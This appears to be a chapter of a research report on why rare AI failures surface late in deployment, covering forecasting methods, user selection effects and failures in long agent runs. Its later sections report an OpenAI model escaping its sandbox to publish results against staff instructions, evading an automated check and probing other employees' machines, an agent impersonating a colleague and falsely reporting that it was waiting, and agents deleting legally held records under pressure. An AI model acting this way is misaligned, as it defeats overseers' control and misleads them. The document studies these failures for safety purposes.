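People may see a failure many times without knowing its cause. Models in the GPT-5 series mentioned goblins and gremlins oddly often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed a training signal that favoured such creatures and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the root cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI employees noticed this as soon as they began testing it in Codex. The quirk was harmless and easy to see, so the delay came from finding its cause.

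Faster adoption exposes a rare failure sooner, but it does much less to shorten the time a developer needs to understand it. Anthropic has twice needed weeks to find the causes of quality problems, despite having plenty of users and complaints. In August 2025, users reported worse answers from Claude, which Anthropic eventually traced to three separate infrastructure bugs, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). In spring 2026, users of its coding tool Claude Code complained for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms varied widely because Anthropic had made three unrelated changes to the product, each affecting a different share of the traffic. The underlying model had not changed.

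### Forecasting rare failures without waiting

Developers can also estimate the rates of some rare failures before most of the use has happened. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, starts from the fact that a model's answers to the same question vary. A model asked a dangerous question 1,000 times may refuse 999 times and comply once. In the paper, a question's elicitation probability is the share of times the model complies, here 1 in 1,000. A test that asks each question once will usually record a refusal and miss the risk.

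They estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every question in a small test set and convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to larger numbers of questions. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line.

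As an invented example, suppose that among 1,000 questions, the cut-off for the riskiest 1 in 100 is an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the cut-off for the riskiest 1 in 1,000 is 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. By extending the line, the method predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would therefore draw a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, a rate that no question in the test set came close to.

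Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with computer-generated questions about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores, so its errors were more often overestimates. They also forecast how often instructions from a business customer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions, though only in multiple-choice questions.

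In the 26-week schedule, a factor of ten separates a 96% chance of a timely sighting from a 28% chance. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later questions would come from the same mixture as the test questions, and they checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas real deployments run to billions of queries. Within those limits, the method lets a developer learn more from slow early adoption. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test questions from past use or a small beta test, so that a thousand real tasks could give some warning about the next hundred thousand.

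Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues found a way to use less. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collected harmful answers from it, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. An answer that is 1,000 times more likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, matched the estimates from repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

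They also showed that small tests can easily mislead. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when they sampled one answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000. Paraphrasing one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes also raised another model's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A rate that a developer measures with one phrasing may therefore be a poor guide to the rate when a customer words the same request differently. The experiments covered single exchanges with small models that do not reason at length, and the technique needs access to a model's internals, which developers have but most outsiders lack.

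For still rarer events, estimates become less reliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in models of only one to four layers. Methods that search for inputs that cause the event often found none and estimated its probability as zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability. A zero from such a search is no more reassuring than a short period of real use without a failure.

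These methods all require somebody to specify the bad behaviour in advance. Williams and colleagues tried to relax that requirement by replaying old conversations. They remove the old model's last response from a real ChatGPT conversation, have the unreleased model write a new one, and search the results for misbehaviour, including kinds nobody has listed. In retrospect, their audit would have caught one new problem in GPT-5.1 before release. The model was using its web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

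The largest errors were much worse. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of the calculator trick per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of their big misses came from differences between the replay system and the real product, which engineers can reduce. Changes in what users asked accounted for much less. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming each problem would stay as common as it had been in the previous model, though they beat that assumption on the problems whose rates changed most.

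Replaying past conversations works best where there is already plenty of use. Forecasts for the GPT-5 models based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were still usable, though they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. For agents, the researchers replayed 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with another model imitating the responses of the software tools. By the end, a model asked to tell real sessions from imitations did little better than chance. But the method needs original sessions, so a company that has never used an agent for payroll has none to replay for that task.

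## Who uses new models first, and how that skews the failures seen

Calculations about rare failures require only the average risk across a model's tasks, but that average changes as new people bring new kinds of work. People who try a model in its first weeks are seldom representative of those who later depend on it. The resulting distortion in what a developer observes, called a selection effect, can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it will prove to be.

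### How the mix of users sets the failure rate

The overall failure rate is each group's share of the tasks times its own failure rate, added up over all the groups:

*observed failure rate = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ*

Here *s* is a group's share of all tasks, and *f* is the proportion of its tasks in which the model fails.

A hypothetical model fails harmfully in 1% of experts' tasks and 5% of everyone else's, perhaps because experts ask more precisely and catch bad answers before acting on them. At first, experts supply 80% of the tasks, so the observed rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. Later, experts' share falls to 20% and the rate rises to 4.2%, even though the model has not changed.

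This can mislead a developer who compares one model with the next. If experts are still the main users of the new model while the old one has reached everybody, the failure rate seems to fall from 4.2% to 1.8% even if the two models are equally risky. The developer can also make the opposite mistake. A successor that halves the failure rate in both groups but attracts the reversed mix of users has a rate of 2.1%. It looks worse than its predecessor, which had a rate of 1.8% when experts were its main users, although it is safer for both groups.

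The mix of users also affects whether a rare failure appears at all. Suppose a weakness affects only non-experts, in 1 of every 50,000 of their tasks. If experts do 80% of the work, the rate across all tasks is 1 in 250,000. On the 13-week release schedule discussed earlier, with 12,500 useful tasks, the chance of seeing the failure in time is about 5%, compared with 22% if non-experts did all the work.

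### How early users can make a model look worse

Early users may also give a model harder work. Anthropic reported in the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, that success falls as tasks get longer. Through the API, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of tasks that would take more than five hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. If early customers sent equal numbers of these short and long tasks, 47.5% would fail. If only one in ten of later customers' tasks were long, 41.5% would fail, again with no change in the model. Most of these failures are probably just poor work, but an agent also has more opportunities to do damage on a long job.

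In Claude's chat product, success declined much more slowly as tasks got longer. Anthropic estimated that it would fall below 50% only for tasks of around 19 hours, compared with 3.5 hours through the API, and attributed the difference to people correcting Claude as they went. An ambitious early user who supervises Claude closely may therefore see fewer failures than a casual user who doesn't.

Enthusiasts may also report a larger share of their failures, which affects the reported rate even when the true rate stays the same. Each group's term therefore needs a third factor, *r*, the proportion of its failures that it reports. In the example, experts report half of their failures and everyone else reports one in twenty.

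| Experts' share of tasks | True failure rate | Reported failures as a share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 0.38% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 0.30% |

Reports fall by a third while harm more than doubles. A developer who relied on complaints would think that the model was getting safer.

### The people who come first

The most detailed evidence about users comes from the developers. For the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) surveyed a random sample of Claude users and linked their answers to their usage from mid-May to early June. It dropped people with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700. Roughly 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of American jobs. Another 23% were managers, who hold 7% of jobs. Only 12% were women. The sample may exaggerate the skew, because keen users were probably more likely to answer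 and the cut-off removed occasional users. But computer and mathematical tasks also make up close to 30% of Claude usage.

Job titles are a poor guide to what people do with a model. Managers were almost a quarter of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Women used Claude Code less than men in similar occupations, and the share of sessions in which they handed over whole tasks with little input was 7.3 percentage points lower. If a mostly male user base becomes more balanced, Claude may do a smaller share of its work unsupervised, which could change the kinds of failure Anthropic sees.

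The March edition sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, and a million API records from 5 to 12 February (Anthropic, 2026). Claude.ai users who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely than newer ones to use it for work. The tasks that attracted the longest-standing users included AI research and startup fundraising, while those that attracted the newest included writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing food for a party. Experienced users also worked back and forth with Claude more often, while newer ones were more likely to give an instruction and leave Claude to carry it out.

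Experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when it also allowed for the model, country and type of use. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Anthropic notes that people who tried Claude a year ago and gave up are missing from the data, so some of the gap may come from dissatisfied users leaving. Whether the experienced users learned or were always better at this, a model's record will look somewhat better among them than among newcomers. This gap is much smaller than the fivefold difference in the invented example, but it concerns ordinary success, and the gap in harmful failures may be larger or smaller.

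The models people choose are better evidence of who uses new models first than how early they signed up for a product. In the March sample, paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. For each extra $10 in the hourly wage attached to a task, the share using Opus was 1.5 percentage points higher, or 2.8 points higher through the API. By June, Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions but 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products. Early evidence about a top model is therefore likely to come disproportionately from programmers and well-paid work.

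ChatGPT's users are a broader group. The main study of them, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), also comes from the developer, though with academic co-authors. It used AI classifiers to label one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on individual plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Only 4.2% of messages concerned programming, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier study. We would learn little about ChatGPT's users from a safety record built mainly on Claude's users, and vice versa.

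The make-up of ChatGPT's users also changed quickly. In the first months after its launch in November 2022, about 80% of active users whose names indicated a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025 the figure was 48%. Users aged 18 to 25 still sent about 46% of messages from adults who had stated their age. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total in a year, and most of that rise came from existing users changing their habits.

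The mix of tasks can shift even if nobody joins or leaves. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of people who had signed up since October 2025. After six months they were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A developer that studied only each person's first month would miss half the kinds of task they try within six months.

These shifts make measures of quality hard to interpret. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to detect satisfaction or annoyance in the user's next message. Satisfied replies outnumbered annoyed ones by more than seven to one in conversations about personal feelings and relationships, games and small talk, but only by 2.7 to one in technical help and 1.7 to one in work with images and other media. Across all topics, the ratio rose from about three to more than four between late 2024 and July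 2025. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of messages in the year to July, which would have raised the overall ratio even if the answers had not improved. Work with images grew from 2% to 7%, which would have lowered it. The overall ratio alone is therefore not enough to tell how much of the rise came from better models rather than easier requests.

More recent data suggest that the user base is still widening. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (August 2026) reports that use by people over 35 was rising in nearly every country, and that their share of messages in France and Czechia had grown by more than 10 percentage points in a year. Under-35s still sent the largest share in the first quarter, according to OpenAI (2026). The newest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 but excludes company accounts and Codex. OpenAI warns that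 it probably underrepresents business and technical use, which is where people use a new model's agent abilities most.

### Countries and companies

The 20 countries with the most use of Claude per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in Anthropic's March edition, up from 45%. Where few people use Claude, early adopters with specialised technical tasks still dominate, so average use in a poor country can look surprisingly sophisticated. ChatGPT, by contrast, has had its fastest relative growth since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English. Safety tests written in English can miss failures that these users encounter.

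Who adopts early also depends on the product. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* examined conversations with a free, widely available chatbot and found that schoolwork was the most common use in most countries, especially poor ones. Leisure use was more common in richer countries. So within the same country, students may be the first to use a free chatbot, while engineers are the first to use a paid coding agent.

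Large American companies adopt AI before smaller ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), charts the Census Bureau's business survey results up to the release of 22 October 2026, averaging six surveys at a time. It shows that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Larger firms also led from December to early May, when about 37% of the largest class used AI, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

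Adoption also varies by industry. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a special supplement to the same survey, found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI, compared with 18% of all firms. Among adopters, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found more use at younger and more productive firms.

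None of these surveys counted failures, so we can only infer what they imply about safety. A large bank usually has security staff and someone who checks payments before they go out. A builder with twelve employees may have neither, so a mistake that the bank would catch could empty the builder's account. But the bank's systems are more complex and interconnected, and an agent with access to them can do damage that the builder's agent could not. Early evidence from big companies is therefore likely to be strong on failures in complex systems and weak on failures that happen because nobody checks the agent's work.

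### Lead users as a preview

In 1986 Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, introduced the term "lead users" for people who have a need months or years before most of the market and would benefit greatly from a solution. Companies study lead users to learn what ordinary customers will want later. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could study them to learn how a model will fail when ordinary customers start using it in the same ways.

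AI companies' own staff are an extreme case of early users. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that 59% of the company's staff thought AI cut the time needed for suitable tasks to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. These are self-reported estimates, and enthusiasm may explain part of the difference. But if staff do delegate more, they should encounter the failures of heavy delegation earlier.

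Early users' failures warn of later ones only when later customers use the model in similar ways. An engineer who lets an agent run overnight may discover how it mishandles permissions long before a payroll clerk gives it access to salaries. But the engineer's experience is a poor guide to how a model will answer a worried parent asking about a child's fever. ChatGPT's history contains both patterns. People deepen their use over time, but the growth in messages has come mostly from non-work use.

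The selection effect is small for everyday questions, because an upgrade that replaces the current ChatGPT model reaches nearly all existing users at once. But it is large for abilities that people must seek out, pay for or connect to a company's systems.

### What drug safety has measured

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because the patients in a drug trial differ from those who take the drug after approval. *Underrepresentation of Patients 65 Years of Age or Older in Cancer-Treatment Trials* (Hutchins et al., 1999) compared patients in one large American trial network with all Americans who had cancer. People aged 65 or over made up 25% of the trial patients and 63% of Americans with cancer.

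The heart drug spironolactone, which can raise blood potassium to dangerous levels, shows how much can change after a trial. In 1999 the RALES trial found that it reduced deaths from severe heart failure, and that 2% of patients on it developed serious potassium problems, compared with 1% on a placebo. The patients' average age was 65, doctors tested their blood regularly, and the trial excluded people with badly impaired kidneys. *Rates of Hyperkalemia after Publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (Juurlink et al., 2004) found that among older heart-failure patients in Ontario, prescriptions rose from 34 per 1,000 patients in 1994 to 149 per 1,000 in late 2001, and hospital admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000.

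Ordinary patients were older and sicker than those in the trial, but that was only part of the explanation. *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (Wei et al., 2010) found that prescribing also rose sharply in part of Scotland without a rise in such admissions, and suggested that careful monitoring was the likely reason. Similarly, the same AI model can have different failure rates at two similar companies because one checks its agent's work more closely.

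Reporting also changes the longer a product is on the market. In the 1980s J. C. P. Weber noticed that British reports of side effects from anti-inflammatory drugs peaked around the end of the second year on the market and then declined, although people kept taking the drugs. Researchers came to call this the Weber effect. But Hoffman and colleagues (2014) examined American reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010 and found that most did not follow this pattern. A fall in complaints about an AI model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how willing its current users are to complain.

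The comparison with drug trials has limits. Researchers choose trial patients by written criteria, so they know whom they left out, but AI users mostly choose themselves. A drug's formula also stays the same for years, while a chatbot's underlying model may change several times before its users have settled.

### What reweighting can repair

If a developer knows each group's failure rate, it can use reweighting to estimate the later overall rate, multiplying each group's rate by the share of tasks it expects from that group and adding the results. In the invented example, experts supply 800 of the 1,000 tasks and have a 1% failure rate, while everyone else has a 5% rate. If those shares reverse, the overall rate will be 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%.

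The estimate is less precise than one from the right mix of users, because each of the 200 non-expert tasks counts four times. The developer would need nearly four times as many tasks to get the same precision. With fewer non-expert tasks, the estimate can be far off. If only 20 of the 1,000 tasks come from non-experts, there is a 36% chance that none of those 20 fails. The developer would then estimate the non-expert failure rate as zero and forecast about 0.2% overall, roughly a twentieth of the true rate.

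Reweighting also requires predicting who the later users will be, and in late 2022 few people would have predicted that most ChatGPT users would have feminine names within three years. It assumes that early and late users within a group behave alike. But the first nurses to try a model may be those who most enjoy technology, and they may use it differently from nurses whose hospital has told them to use it. Giving the early nurses more weight doesn't correct for that difference.

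Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the data, because there is no failure rate to reweight. Chatterji and colleagues used weights to adjust for changes over time in how heavily OpenAI had sampled messages. But they left out people who gave their age as under 18, those who used ChatGPT without logging in, those who had opted out of training, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. Their reasons were largely practical or related to privacy, and OpenAI may study these groups in other ways. This dataset alone, however, cannot show how the model fails for a 15-year-old or what banned users tried to do with it.

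A developer with no data on a group of users can only set limits on the overall failure rate. Suppose existing users see failures in 2% of tasks, and a group with no record will supply 30% of tasks next year. The existing users then contribute 0.7 × 2% = 1.4% to the overall rate, and the new group adds between 0% and 30%, so the total lies between 1.4% and 31.4%. If the developer first collects 300 tasks from the new group and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the group's failure rate is below about 1%, which narrows the range to between 1.4% and 1.7%. Collecting another million tasks from the existing users instead would leave the upper limit at about 31%.

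## Failures that appear only in long runs and deep integration

Reweighting cannot correct for groups of users or kinds of use that are missing from the data. In a model's first weeks, most people give it short tasks and check the answers. Later, some let it work for hours with access to their files and accounts. Failures that arise only in that kind of work can stay hidden however many short tasks the model completes.

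### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of a harmful mistake at each step, where a step is a single action such as opening a file or sending a message. It will make at least one such mistake in about 2% of 20-step jobs and 63% of 1,000-step jobs. To bring that 63% down to 5%, the developer would have to cut the risk per step to about 0.005%.

If every step carries the same risk, fifty 20-step jobs still provide as much evidence as one 1,000-step job, so a developer can measure the risk on short jobs and calculate it for long ones. That calculation is wrong when the risk of a step depends on what came before it. Suppose instead that the risk starts near zero and rises by 0.0002 percentage points with every step. The agent still fails in 63% of 1,000-step jobs, but in only 0.04% of 20-step jobs. A developer who extrapolated from the short jobs would expect about 2% of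 the long ones to fail.

Risk can rise with depth for several reasons.

| What builds up | What goes wrong | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model has to take into account | The model stops following an earlier instruction | One long run |
| Actions | Steps that are acceptable singly produce a harmful result together | One long run |
| Messages between agents | One agent's mistake becomes another's starting point | One run with several agents |
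| Permissions | The agent can reach systems it no longer needs | Weeks or months |
| Output and trust | People check less of the work | Weeks or months |

A developer can look for problems that build up within a single run by testing the model on longer jobs. But permissions and trust grow through the habits of real customers, which are much harder to reproduce before release.

### Instructions that fade

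An agent's instructions usually sit near the start of a text that grows with every message, file and tool result. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether models keep following rules as that text grows. Twelve models read a policy and then worked through a scripted debugging session. The policy had three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points. In one version of the test, Gamage also loaded descriptions of 20 extra tools, which added about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time.

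A monitor that checked only for the required items would have found nothing wrong, which is a problem because many security rules are prohibitions, such as never revealing a password. The length of the text predicted failure but the number of turns did not, so an agent with many tools might stop following a rule quite early. Repeating the rules restored compliance.

The effect was clear in three of the four models for which Gamage had detailed data, but Google's Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. The rules concerned formatting, which is easy to score and which safety training does not cover. Gamage did not test whether compliance with rules about passwords or customer data declines at the same rate.

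Asking a model to repeat its instructions would not settle whether it obeys them. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) distinguishes finding an instruction in a long text, which is necessary for obeying it, from obeying it.

### Acceptable steps with unacceptable results

An insurer might allow its agent to read claims, write summaries and email repair garages. If the agent summarises a claim that mentions a driver's medical history and emails the summary to the garage, it discloses private medical information through three permitted steps. A manager who approved each step separately might notice nothing, because the email would look like any other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new difficulty for approval systems, since judging an action may require information that the action itself doesn't contain.

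Developers can have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through its API. The company could not reliably link these calls into sessions, so it could judge each action but not what a series of actions achieved. Even a very large sample of this kind can miss a failure in which every action is acceptable on its own.

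### Mistakes that pass between agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents that send each other messages. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that scoring only the final answer hides how agents amplify or correct one another's errors. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted a small error in the instructions of the first agent in a team. When the agents worked in a chain, the error passed from one to the next.

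An error can occur long before its effect is visible. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before a visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

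Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Nothing in the last 80 turns would show a developer what had gone wrong. Faults like this take developers longer to understand, which shortens the feedback window.

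Some failures come from the software around the model. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A test of the model alone would not have revealed this failure.

The rest of the analysis has weaknesses. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate the runs, although they compared its judgements with earlier human labels. In 37 of 88 runs, Claude placed the fault earlier than the step people had marked as decisive. They studied only failures, so they could not tell how often agents ignore contrary evidence and still succeed. Many of the runs were short, with a median of about 33 steps in one group and 9 in another, so passing work between agents can cause trouble well before a run becomes long.

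### Permissions that widen

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, use the term "privilege creep" for permissions that an agent keeps after finishing the work that justified them. They replayed 12 controlled workflows under different permission rules and scored the unneeded access that remained at each step. The average score was 26 when agents received every permission at the start, and 13 when they received permissions only as needed but never lost them. The replay shows how excess access arises, but not how common it is in companies.

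An office might let an agent read invoices in March, write to the accounts in May and send payments in July. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that additions like these can each be reasonable and still leave an agent with too much access. A mistake that would have produced a wrong summary in March could send a wrong payment in July, even if the model hasn't changed. Access can also be hard to withdraw. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke earlier permissions, though most of the commercial agents it examined did.

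### Review that thins

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, new Claude Code users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Somebody who starts five sessions every working day would need 30 weeks to reach 750, while OpenAI's recent releases have come about seven weeks apart. Some people will therefore start using a new model with trust they built up in its predecessors.

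Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be better supervision, since a person who approves hundreds of prompts may read few of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for an informed choice.

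Review can also become less thorough because there is too much to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year with the help of AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

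| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out problems that develop more slowly, because not every defect, outage or decline in how easily engineers can maintain the code leads to a revert.

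A revert also requires somebody to notice a fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of changes contain a serious fault and people find and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 1%. If the share with faults doubles to 4% but people find only a quarter, the revert rate is still 1%. The company's steady figures could therefore result from good AI-written code or from worse code that fewer people examined. He and colleagues studied one company with unlimited AI budgets, so other companies may see smaller gains in output and less strain on reviewers.

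Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of agents' code approved more of it over time while commenting 28% less. It judged loss of attention a better explanation than justified trust, but could not rule out the latter. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. He et al. found that AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than similar ones by the same author in the same month. Reviewers may look harder at the AI-written changes they do examine while examining a smaller share of the total.

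Less questioning can also change what an agent does. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks that they could complete only by breaking a written rule. In one, an agent had to shrink a store of records, but could reach the target only by deleting records under a legal hold. The safe response was to stop and report the problem. Agents broke the rule in 29.2% of runs under ordinary instructions and in 58.3% when the researchers repeatedly told them to finish.

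The researchers then kept up the pressure to finish and varied how the simulated user behaved. Across the three open models, agents broke the rule in 65.3% of runs when the user expressed trust and told them to carry on, and in 41.7% when the user asked them to justify each action. These rates come from scripted users and tasks designed to be impossible, so they do not measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work. They suggest, however, that a model will have a better record with cautious early users, who check as they go, than with trusting ones.

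### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI described its own use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured.

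Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical barrier. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI staff told it to post results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission, and the model followed those. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its results. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already used the idea, and several later record entries cited it.

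In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When an automated check blocked it, the model evaded the check and openly told the user that it was doing so on purpose. OpenAI concluded that safeguards that judge single actions were not enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

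OpenAI paused internal access and changed both the model and the system around it. Staff turned the observed failures into new evaluations and found that improving on these led to safer behaviour in use. They also found that OpenAI's models remembered instructions less well over long runs, the weakness Gamage measured with formatting rules. Training the new model to remember instructions helped it stay within its limits for longer. A new monitor reviewed the whole sequence of actions and could pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

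Before restoring access, staff replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model started a session with broader permissions than it needed. In another, it explored machines unrelated to its task and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. It also issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before taking effect, and OpenAI might have rated it as more severe if it had succeeded.

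OpenAI then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards and said it was still adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

This is the clearest example so far of the feedback loop working for a failure that depends on depth of use. Staff noticed the problem, corrected it and checked the correction before anyone outside OpenAI had the model. But OpenAI assessed its own fix and did not report how many sessions it observed, how often the problem occurred or how long staff took to notice it.

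Both of the cases OpenAI described in detail also arose while the model was working on a set problem, and one was explicitly an evaluation. Longer tests might therefore have revealed them without any deployment. But long tests have dangers of their own. That same month, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The strongest lesson from OpenAI's account is that the length of a test matters, because a ten-minute test would have missed an escape that took an hour.

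### How much autonomy agents get in practice

Customers' agents seldom work alone for an hour. Anthropic reports that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A failure that takes an hour of uninterrupted work to emerge could therefore have appeared in fewer than one turn in 1,000. These figures cover interactive sessions with one coding tool, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users joined.

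Companies that build their own agents often let them do less before a person intervenes. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with data on human intervention, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In the earlier example of rising risk, about 0.01% of 10-step jobs fail, compared with 63% of 1,000-step jobs.

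Teams imposed these limits because reliability was their biggest problem. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, people had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox with strict checks. Some agents could read a company's systems but not change them. These limits protect customers, but they also prevent the failures that a developer would need to see before customers relax the limits.

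Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks. McKinsey's survey showed that agents have spread since then, but many of the newer ones may also do short, supervised jobs.

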